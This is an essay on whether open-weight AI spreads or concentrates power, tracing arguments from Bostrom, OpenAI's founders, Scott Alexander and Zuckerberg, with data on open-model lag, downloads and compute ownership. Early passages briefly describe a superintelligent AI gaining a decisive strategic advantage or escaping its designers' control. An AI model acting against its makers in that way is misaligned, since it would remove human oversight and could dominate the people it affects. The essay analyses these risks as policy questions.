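# Does open AI distribute power? The arguments from Bostrom's 2016 analysis to Meta's open-source case, and the evidence since

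## What early risk analysts and Meta each said about openness

In the broad sense, AI is open when its developer gives outsiders more than a finished service. The developer might release scientific papers, code, or the trained model itself. A modern model consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed if outsiders can use it only through its developer's service or partners.

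People who worry about AI have disagreed since about 2015 over whether openness spreads power or mostly danger. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the most careful early analysis. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the best-known case for openness in 2024. Meta owns Facebook and gives away its Llama models.

### The fear of a single winner

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what would happen if machines came to surpass people at nearly every kind of thinking, and if the last stretch of that progress was fast. A project slightly ahead of its rivals might then gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technology and other strengths to dominate the world completely. The project's owners could hold that power, or the AI itself could, acting against its makers' wishes.

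Bostrom favoured collaboration between rival projects, but he did not conclude that developers should publish everything. The book's section on collaboration, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28* summarises, starts with the risk of a race. If several projects are close to success and the first gets most of the prize, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. He proposed that the rivals work together and commit early to developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. An international project of this kind might warrant security so tight that it would work almost cut off from the world.

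Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected in the same guide that safety and capability may not be so directly opposed. Customers might reward careful companies, and AI that works closely with people might have to be safe to be useful. The objection matters to the later dispute because a race endangers safety only to the extent that safety takes time or reduces performance.

### OpenAI's answer and Alexander's reply

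On 11 December 2015 a group of researchers and investors announced a non-profit laboratory with a different answer to the fear of a single winner. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion. The founders wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and, in the wording now on the company's website, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording limited this distribution to what was safe. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the day of the announcement with the words "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later.

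Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the co-chairs, explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", since no person or small group could then have an AI superpower. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly stronger than everything else if it went wrong or a bad actor got control of it. They were claiming both that wide access prevents domination and that the well-meaning majority, once it has AI, can contain the rest, and either claim could fail without the other.

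Six days after the announcement, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander replied on his widely read blog, Slate Star Codex. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he rejected the question about Dr. Evil. Musk and Altman had talked about who would *use* a superhuman AI, as though using it were easy. Alexander thought that if anyone had usable control over the first superintelligence, that would be better than we have a right to expect.

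Alexander therefore replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, and Dr. Good's only hope is to have all the best researchers. Publishing the research removes that advantage and lets the least careful competent person determine how soon a dangerous system is built. If Dr. Good works out the principles and releases them but holds off on building the system, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and build it.

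Alexander was explicit that the argument assumes both that AI might jump from feeble to superhuman in a short time (a "hard takeoff") and that controlling it is difficult. Alexander granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, there will be many roughly equal AIs, the important question becomes who controls them, and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense.

Alexander also doubted that the benefits were worth much even then. He argued that governments break up monopolies and regulate abuses, so a company could escape their control only by becoming more powerful than the state before the state noticed. That could happen only with a very fast takeoff, in which case he thought sharing the research would be a terrible idea. His argument overlooks that the government may itself have the AI, and that a company can have a great deal of power over people's lives without being able to defeat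 an army.

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander directly, aiming to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the AI safety community, where many people feared leaving the power to create general AI and determine its values in few hands. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted much of Alexander's point. He wrote in an email, which Willison (2024) later quoted, that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

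### Bostrom's 2016 analysis

Both sides had stated their case before Bostrom (2016) wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, but nobody had analyzed the question systematically. The paper came out as a technical report and, in 2017, in the journal *Global Policy*. Unless he specified otherwise, Bostrom used "openness" to mean promptly and continuously releasing all relevant source code into the public domain, and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He also treated openness as a matter of degree along several dimensions, since a laboratory can be open about its safety methods, goals or capabilities while keeping its code private.

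Bostrom judged the long-term effects of openness against two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the individuals and institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant would solve the control problem but not the political one. Musk's argument is almost entirely about the political problem and Alexander's is mostly about control, which partly explains why they seem not to address each other's points.

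Openness could affect these problems by speeding up AI development, making the race closer, and bringing more outsiders into the work.

Bostrom gave little weight to the speed of AI progress, because he expected a bit more openness to change it only modestly. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare. More openness may also shift the balance of research against safety, since safety researchers already tend to publish and so would gain less from it. But superintelligence that arrives sooner might prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

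Bostrom gave more weight to the prospect that openness would make the race closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mainly in compute (processing power) and data, so more of them can stay near the leading edge. This makes the control problem harder, because a leader with rivals close behind cannot easily slow down or accept a safer but weaker system. A closer race could also help with the political problem. Bostrom quoted Musk on this point and accepted that it makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

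Even that concession had a condition attached. Which groups gain from openness depends on what is scarce. If compute is the bottleneck, influence will tend to follow existing wealth and state power, because money buys compute and governments can to some extent control it. If the bottleneck is a last missing idea, and enough hardware to exploit it already exists, openness could *raise* the chance that a small group captures the future. Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose an AI needs *k* key ideas, and each researcher hits on any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Over *y* years a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability

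*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

and finds all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* researchers who pool their work, the chance of finding each idea rises to

*q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*)

so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. To put illustrative numbers on it, let *r* be 0.01 and compare a team of ten with a loner over one year. With three ideas missing, the team is about 870 times as likely to get there. If the first two ideas are public and only one is missing, the team's advantage falls to less than ten times. Secrecy favours big organisations, and openness gives the man in the garage a chance. Whether that counts as distributing power depends on what he does when he wins.

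Openness also lowers the chance of a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This differs from the previous point because a singleton could be either democratic or despotic. Bostrom was interested in singletons because they can solve problems of global coordination. If some future technology makes destruction easy and protection very hard, a world with many independent powers may not survive it, so he considered a lower chance of a singleton a possibly catastrophic downside. Many defenders of openness would call the same effect a benefit, even if they agreed with Bostrom on every causal step.

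The main argument for openness on control was that it would involve more people from outside the laboratories. Outside experts may be less prone to a laboratory's groupthink and may care more than insiders about safety as a public good. Openness about capabilities and plans would also give governments and the public more warning, though a laboratory can share this information without releasing any code.

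### A mixed verdict

Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term. Openness spreads existing technology at little cost, and he expected the economic gains to outweigh the harms.

Bostrom did not reach a single overall verdict on openness's long-term effects. He thought the closer race had an important negative effect on control. It would also make a small group less likely to monopolise AI, which he counted as a benefit, but its political effects as a whole still seemed to him negative when judged by existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss). He thought wider engagement had an important positive effect on control and was probably good politically as well. He also called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least where it does not lead to too much openness of other kinds, and he generally welcomed openness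 about goals and governance, so the paper is not a case against openness as such. His reservations were about open science and code, chiefly in the final stages before advanced AI, because anything published long before then would probably have spread by that point anyway.

Bostrom's negative judgement on competition also depends on giving future generations the same weight as people now alive. If living people take priority, faster AI development matters much more, because almost 1% of the population dies each year and superintelligence might greatly extend the lives of those who remain. A closer race also becomes easier to defend, because it makes the benefits more likely to spread widely, and someone alive today would gain far more by going from no share of an enormously rich future to a small one than from a small share to a large one. A reader who accepts all of Bostrom's causal analysis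 could therefore reasonably end up closer to Musk's view.

### Zuckerberg's letter

Zuckerberg's open letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which accompanied the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, was much less tentative. He argued that open models are good for developers, for Meta and for the world. Developers can adapt a model to their own needs, run it without sending their data to another company, and avoid depending on a single supplier. Meta avoids such dependence too. Zuckerberg traced much of his enthusiasm to building Meta's services on Apple's closed platform, as Shibu (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*.

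Zuckerberg argued that openness is good for the world because it gives more people the benefits of AI and ensures that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also argued that open models should be safer than closed ones, because many outsiders can examine them for unintended faults and large institutions with more compute can restrain smaller attackers who deliberately misuse them.

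Musk and Altman had made much of this case in 2015. Zuckerberg's argument about concentration is Musk's, applied to companies instead of a would-be world ruler. His argument about misuse resembles Altman's answer on Dr. Evil, with compute added. Bostrom had already granted the benefit of outside scrutiny. But Zuckerberg said openness would *ensure* that power did not concentrate, while Bostrom thought only that it made monopoly *less likely*. Zuckerberg also did not address Bostrom's central worry, that a leader with close rivals loses the ability to slow down.

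According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), sceptics thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field by giving away a powerful model. That is plausible, and it fits a pattern Bostrom had described, in which a firm profits from giving software away because it owns something else that becomes more valuable as a result. Meta earns its money from advertising, so a free model costs it less than it would cost a company that sells access to one. This motive wouldn't make the letter's claims about power and safety false, but it does bear on how long Meta would keep releasing its best work. In August 2026, Zuckerberg widened the argument into a general theory of safety through a balance of power. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta had trained its new Glimmer models on the outputs of a larger model,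 Muse Spark, which it kept proprietary.

### Publishing the science and releasing the weights

Zuckerberg called Llama "open source", a term from ordinary software, where source code is the human-readable text that programmers write. Anyone who has the source code and a licence to use it can see how the program works, change it and rebuild it from scratch. A model's weights are numbers produced by running training code over a vast body of data on many processors, and nobody can work out from the weights alone how to reproduce that training. Open-source AI in the strict sense therefore means a model that comes with both the freedom and the materials to study, change and share it, including the training code and adequate information about the data. Meta did not publish Llama's training data, and its licence required the very largest companies to ask for permission. Llama is an open-weight model,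 which is what Meta means by "open source".

A larger mismatch lies between Meta's practice and Bostrom's analysis. Bostrom wrote mostly about publishing science and code, and did not discuss trained weights at all. In 2016 this was a natural way to think about openness, since the big laboratories were presenting their methods at conferences and releasing their programming tools. What Meta released eight years later was the finished product. (It published a long technical paper as well, so the line is not perfectly clean.)

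Published methods mainly help people who can already afford to train a large model, while downloadable weights help anyone with enough hardware to *run* the model. That is a much lower bar, because the developer has already paid for the training. A hospital can run Llama on its own machines and adjust it by fine-tuning, a further round of training that costs far less than the original. Having the weights does not enable the hospital to make the next Llama. Other developers can build on the weights or use the model's outputs as training material, which helps somewhat, but matching the frontier, the most capable models of the day, still takes compute, data and know-how that are not in the download.

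Bostrom's conclusions therefore need adjusting for Meta's case. Releasing weights looks more likely than publishing papers to let ordinary people share in AI's benefits and to help outsiders find faults, since outsiders can test the actual system. It looks less likely to tighten the race, at least where the developer keeps its methods and its next model to itself. But that secrecy also makes releasing weights less likely to break up power, if power belongs mainly to whoever can build the next system. Weights make misuse easier in one respect, because someone who downloads them doesn't need the supercomputer that Alexander's Dr. Amoral needed to turn the downloaded plans into an AI. This applies only to models that their makers have already finished and chosen to release.

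## How AI capability spreads, with and without open weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses control of that model because nobody can recall the copies. Keeping the weights secret doesn't entirely stop the capability from spreading, since outsiders can train on the model's outputs, steal the weights, or independently build something as good. Zuckerberg's case for openness depends on both facts. Open weights must reach people who would otherwise lack access, and rivals must match or steal closed models soon enough that secrecy achieves little.

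### What people can do with released weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a large one takes a lot of memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) described a model with 816 billion parameters (roughly, weights) that runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the model would take up 816 GB of the combined 1,024 GB, leaving about 200 GB for the text in progress and everything else. At two bytes per weight, a common format for newly trained models, it would need 1,632 GB and wouldn't fit.

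The model runs fast enough for one person because it uses only 42 billion of its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). Reading those weights, which take up 42 GB, at the chip's 1.2 terabytes a second takes 0.035 seconds. If the two machines take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second, well short of what a company's whole staff would need.

Meta gave no price for the hardware. Apple sold an earlier 512 GB version of the same computer for about $9,500 in 2025, so a pair would have cost roughly $19,000. A small firm, a university department or a rich enthusiast can afford that, but most households can't. The strongest open-weight models need more than two machines. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Holding them at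 one byte each would take six of the 512 GB machines.

Most downloads are therefore of much smaller models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The average downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million, which is small enough to run on a phone. A minority of users with powerful hardware pulled up the average. People with less powerful hardware also have to use weaker models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

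People who cannot run a large model themselves can rent access to one. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, seven companies offered access to it over the internet on the first day. Since several hosts can offer the same model, they compete on price, and no single company can withdraw it from everyone. Customers still depend on somebody else's computers, much as OpenAI's customers do.

People who have a model's weights can also fine-tune it for a new purpose or quantise it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Longpre and colleagues found that a few groups specialising in repackaging models in these ways accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, so these intermediaries partly determine which models ordinary users can run. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 170,000 derived models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese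 news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. The people who make derived models still depend on Alibaba or another developer for the next base model.

### How capability gets out of a closed model

Anyone with customer access to a closed model can try to distill it by sending it many prompts, collecting the answers, and training another model to produce similar ones. This takes compute and a reasonably good model to start from, and it passes on only what shows up in the answers. Developers try to prevent distillation by forbidding it in their terms of use, blocking suspicious accounts, and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning.

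In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Zuckerberg took the other side in his August essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*. He defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and argued that the US could not lead in open models if it restricted such learning. Meta would gain from such a rule, because other companies have stronger models to learn from. The principle also doesn't settle whether a company may open accounts under false pretences to observe a model.

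Theft gives the thief the whole model at once. Zuckerberg wrote in his 2024 letter that models that fit on a thumb drive are relatively easy to steal. Even 816 GB fits on an ordinary one-terabyte portable drive, and would take under two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. The hard part is getting access to the file, which depends on the developer's security. The best-known leak of weights was from Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta offered it to approved researchers in early 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Stolen weights lose much of their value within months as newer models overtake them, so a thief would have to steal again to keep up.

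Rivals can also reach the same capability through their own research. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not publish the method. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that beat o1-preview's scores on several benchmarks, with a paper on how it had trained the model. Rivals who know that something works can stop wasting effort on approaches that don't, and they can hire people and read related research. But OpenAI said at the time that it had signs of distillation by DeepSeek, meaning training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have relied only on its own research.

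Catching up seems to take much less compute than leading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's capability index, and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch labels the GPT-5 compute figure speculative, but it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from better algorithms and how much from distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. Either could help rivals catch up with less compute, even if the leading developer keeps its weights secret.

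### How far behind open models are

The usual way to express the gap is as a length of time. Suppose an open-weight model with score *s* comes out on day *D*, and *T*(*s*) is the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least *s*. Then

lag = *D* − *T*(*s*)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this formula to a composite index meant to keep scores comparable over several years. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. A variant of the formula uses the current date for *D*, so the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December it had reached 93 days for K3.1 Pro, so the model could correctly be described as either two or three months behind, depending on the version of the formula.

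Epoch AI uses a different index and averages over the leading open-weight models. It put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a calculation like Raschka's with a third index.

| Date | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days at release | Raschka |
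| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days at release | Raschka |
| October 2025 | Average of leading models | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| January–May 2026 | Average of leading models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 days at release | Raschka |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 93 days | Raschka |
| 3 December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon), the best American one | 177 days | Raschka |

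Over these two and a half years, the leading open-weight models have mostly stayed two to five months behind, with no clear sign that they are about to catch up. The best American open-weight model was 71 days behind in July 2024 and is now about six months behind.

The measured lag between closed and open models depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models* (2026) used 17 benchmarks and measured how long after a closed model passed a set score an open one did the same. The lag was about four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. This is probably because some developers of open models let test questions into their training data or tune their models to well-known tests. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because careful testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly configured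 host lowers a model's scores. Still, the lag on unfamiliar work is probably longer than the headline index suggests.

The lag also varies by task. When Kimi K3 came out, it led the closed models on a test of building web pages. But Mozilla reported that Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of it on expert-graded professional work, which means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a furniture-assembly test of visual reasoning, and the lag in cyber capability is also longer than average.

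Even two broad indexes can give different results. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* found that the curve changed noticeably when it switched from a widely used composite score to Epoch's index, which jointly estimates test difficulty and model ability. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.5, 145 to 155, includes the scores of both OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 and its GPT-5.2 from December. A one-month difference between two lag estimates therefore doesn't mean much.

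A lag in months also doesn't show by itself how large the difference in ability is. Mozilla estimated that open models lag by 4.4 months in the length of task, measured in human working time, that they can complete half the time. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger difference. All these figures leave out models that developers have built but not released. They also count only the scores that open models have matched, and nobody can yet know how long it will take to match today's best closed model.

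### Which countries and firms supply the models

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models from November 2023 to March 2026. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in the summer of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, over four-fifths of the Chinese total, and Meta's Llama had 476 million, about two-thirds of the American total.

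Longpre and colleagues found a much narrower Chinese lead for models created in the year to August 2025, when China had 17.1% of downloads and the US had 15.8%. They included image and speech models, and counted at most one download per user per day. Both national shares are also low because more than half of the downloads were of models uploaded by individuals and international online groups, many of whom were repackaging a company's model. Lambert and Brand, by contrast, count every request for a file, so automated software that keeps fetching the same small model inflates their total. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as six rival organisations combined.

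Alibaba's Qwen models have since clearly overtaken Meta's and Google's in downloads. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*, reported in August that Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads for 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, gave Hugging Face's figures for Google and Meta as 418 million and 227 million. Alibaba's own claim for Qwen was higher, at more than 3 billion, which is a good reason to prefer Hugging Face's count.

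Researchers have shifted in the same direction. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among research papers that used a single model family, Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, and Qwen alone 49.9%. Companies that build on others' weights have shifted too. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's summer report.

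These figures only partly support the idea that openness spreads power. Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with a standard economic index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares. Concentration fell sharply up to 2024, as Google, Meta and OpenAI lost share to hobbyists and online communities, then began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen gained share. Open weights broke up one small group's hold on this market but also let another group form in China.

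### Meta's two forecasts

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but they did not. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key open-weight releases up to August 2026, and the last one from Meta is Llama 3.1, which the letter announced. Chinese open models passed American ones in human preference ratings in December 2024, before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta kept its next major model, Muse Spark, closed, and it still trailed the leaders. Epoch AI scored it at 155 in April 2026, compared with 158 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro from the month before. By August, Zuckerberg was promising to "resume" open releases. Muse Spark Open made Meta the leading American supplier of open weights from October until Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

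Zuckerberg also predicted that Llama 3.1 would be a turning point, after which most developers would begin to use mainly open models. The evidence is mixed, partly because "developers" and "mainly" could each mean several things.

The best evidence in its favour is a survey of developers in Mozilla's report, in which 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 29% used open models exclusively, while 50% used both and 21% used only closed models. These groups add up to 100%, so the figures exclude developers who use neither. The survey doesn't show which kind the 50% relied on more. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely to make it into a finished product, and people who abandoned them mostly cited the work of running them. Mozilla has campaigned for open software since its founding, so it had no obvious reason to play up that result.

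Estimates of how much people use open models vary widely. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. Longpre and colleagues had warned that OpenRouter attracts people looking for models they can't easily get elsewhere, and someone who uses only OpenAI's models has little reason to go through it. 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for building web applications. Longpre and colleagues cited a 2025 estimate that closed models had 80% of all usage. In research, where open weights have the clearest advantages, the figures in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* imply that about 44% of papers using a single model family used an open one.

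Most developers now use open models for something, but the evidence doesn't show that most rely mainly on them. Llama has not benefited much from this use. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, counting only the ten most used open models each month.

### Would closing American models have stopped China?

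Some of Meta's critics wanted American companies to keep their model weights from China. Zuckerberg replied in the letter that this would not work, because America's adversaries are good at espionage and most technology companies are poor at stopping it. He thought that if all models were closed, most likely only a few big companies and America's rivals would have the leading ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out.

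The critics gained an example in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions under the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military questions and intelligence work. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company said any use by the army was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to prevent such use. Meta also argued that a single outdated model was irrelevant compared with China's own investment in AI.

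Meta was probably right about the scale. The researchers used a small model and reportedly adapted it with only about 100,000 military dialogue records. By 2024, they could have started from a Chinese model instead. The case is much better evidence that terms of use don't bind a foreign army than that Llama gave this army anything important. Keeping weights closed would deny a rival something only when the model is well ahead of what the rival can already get, and Llama wasn't.

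The period after 2024 is a rough test of Zuckerberg's claim that closing American models would not stop China. Most of the strongest American models were closed throughout, and Meta stopped releasing major open ones for over a year, yet Chinese developers kept pace. Moonshot's own tests put Kimi K3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 overall, though behind Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the closed frontier, while the best American open-weight model is about six months behind, so released American weights can't be what keeps China close. Zuckerberg was right that closing them would not stop China, though the public record supports Chinese engineering and distillation as the explanation more than the espionage he emphasised.

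If Anthropic's account of distillation is accurate, though, some Chinese progress relied on access to closed American models, which the American companies could reduce without giving up their business. It's unknown how much the lag would then grow. Sixteen million exchanges is a lot of training material for a particular skill such as writing code, but nobody outside the Chinese companies can say how much worse their models would have been without it. Distillation also can't fully explain a model like K3, because Moonshot had to design and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters before it could usefully learn from another model's answers.

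Slowing China is a more modest aim than stopping it, and in the 2026 essay Zuckerberg himself called American export controls on chips successful and wanted them to continue. He also wrote that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". This is in tension with the letter. If a two-month lead is that valuable, a policy that only delays a rival could be worthwhile, and releasing the weights of a true frontier model would give that lead away immediately. Meta has not yet faced that choice, because none of its open models has been clearly ahead of the best closed models.

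The other half of the prediction, about who would miss out, was wrong for a reason few people on either side expected. The leading American companies did mostly keep their models closed, but Chinese companies give theirs away, so a start-up or a university can download a model about three months behind the best. Zuckerberg had assumed that America's rivals would keep their leading models to themselves. If they had, the best open-weight models would be American and about six months behind. In *The Future is for Everyone* he opposed restricting access to foreign open models, arguing that this would lower the quality of AI people could get and centralise it. On current figures he is right about the quality, since such a restriction would set people who rely on open models back by about three months.

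## Whether access to models gives people power

People with enough hardware can download a model about three months behind the best, and others can rent one. For Zuckerberg's argument to work, having a model must also give them power. Power is usually relative, because what people can get done against opposition depends on what their opponents have. Some other benefits of AI don't depend on what anyone else has. If a model helps a family doctor catch an illness early, the patient gains even if a nearby hospital has a better model.

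In Meta's August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to. If everyone had one, he argued, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money. This follows if all the lawyers are equally good. But he also argued in the essay that society can hold off criminals because defenders will have "more compute to generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". If so, a landlord who can afford more compute than a tenant would have a better superintelligent lawyer, and money would still give one side an advantage in court.

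### If compute is scarce

Bostrom had this case in mind when he wrote that, if compute is the bottleneck, influence tends to follow existing wealth and state power. He thought compute was at least fairly widely distributed, including between countries. Algorithmic breakthroughs are less evenly distributed, because one company or a few friends might stumble on a crucial idea but are much less likely to gain control of most of the world's processors.

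Some people would rather have existing governments, elites and ordinary citizens share control of AI in proportion to their current wealth and power than leave it to whichever laboratory gets lucky. Bostrom pointed out that they have a reason to favour openness, since it makes hardware more likely to decide the outcome. This is a real argument for openness, but it differs from Zuckerberg's because sharing control in this way would roughly preserve the present distribution of power.

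Under Meta's plans, influence could follow wealth. Zuckerberg accepts that compute will always be finite. He promises a free service for billions of people and, for those who want more, an auction meant to send capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. An auction measures value by what people will pay, and rich people can pay more. The free service would still give poor people far more than they have now, but not equal influence over what the machines do.

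### If one idea is missing

Bostrom's simple model of the opposite case, in which the hardware exists and only ideas are missing, shows how much openness could help small groups. Keep the discovery rate *r* at 0.01, but give everyone five years instead of one. A lone researcher then finds any particular idea with probability

*p* = 1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.049

and a team of ten finds it with probability

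*q* = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.393

Since success requires all *k* ideas, the chances are *p*^*k* and *q*^*k*.

| Ideas missing (*k*) | Lone researcher's chance | Team of ten's chance | Team's advantage, (*q*/*p*)^*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 39% | 8 times |
| 2 | 0.24% | 15% | 65 times |
| 3 | 0.012% | 6.1% | 525 times |
| 5 | 1 in 3.6 million | 0.94% | 34,000 times |

If one idea is missing, the team is eight times as likely to succeed. This is slightly less than its tenfold advantage in size because finding the same idea twice doesn't help. Each additional missing idea multiplies the team's relative likelihood of success by eight.

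When researchers publish their ideas, the number of missing ideas, *k*, falls for everyone. If it falls from five to one, the team's chance of success rises about 42-fold and the loner's rises about 177,000-fold. If a hundred loners work separately in competition with the team, and five ideas are missing, the team is still about 340 times as likely to succeed as all of them put together. If only one idea is missing, ten times as many loners as team members are looking for it. If anyone finds it, a loner will be first ten times out of eleven, though nobody can predict which loner.

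The model leaves out the cost of training. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. If success requires that much money as well as the missing ideas, loners can't compete however small *k* gets, which leaves only the few organisations that can pay. Releasing weights also lowers *k* less than publishing research does, since people can use a finished model without learning most of the ideas behind it.

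The record so far looks mostly like Bostrom's hardware case. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, which showed that a developer who is catching up can use much less compute. But training Kimi K2.5 still took far more compute than a hobbyist would have, an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, would have needed around 460 years to do that many at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

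Better software could still outweigh an advantage in compute. Zuckerberg wrote that an AI working on its own efficiency might get 100 or more times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. If only one company achieved a 100-fold gain, and it had a share *s* of the world's compute, it would have the equivalent of 100*s*, against 1 − *s* for everyone else combined. It would pull ahead of all of them together once *s* exceeded 1/101, or about 1%. Zuckerberg recognized this danger. He suggested that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, and that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies should build enough compute to devote most of it to goals that people set. His proposal doesn't involve open weights, and it relies on the companies that own the compute to keep their word about how they use it.

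### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership became more concentrated even as open-weight models became far more capable and people downloaded them in enormous numbers. The estimate misses some owners and rests partly on outside analysts' figures, so the exact increase is uncertain, but the estimate would have to be very wrong for compute to be widely distributed.

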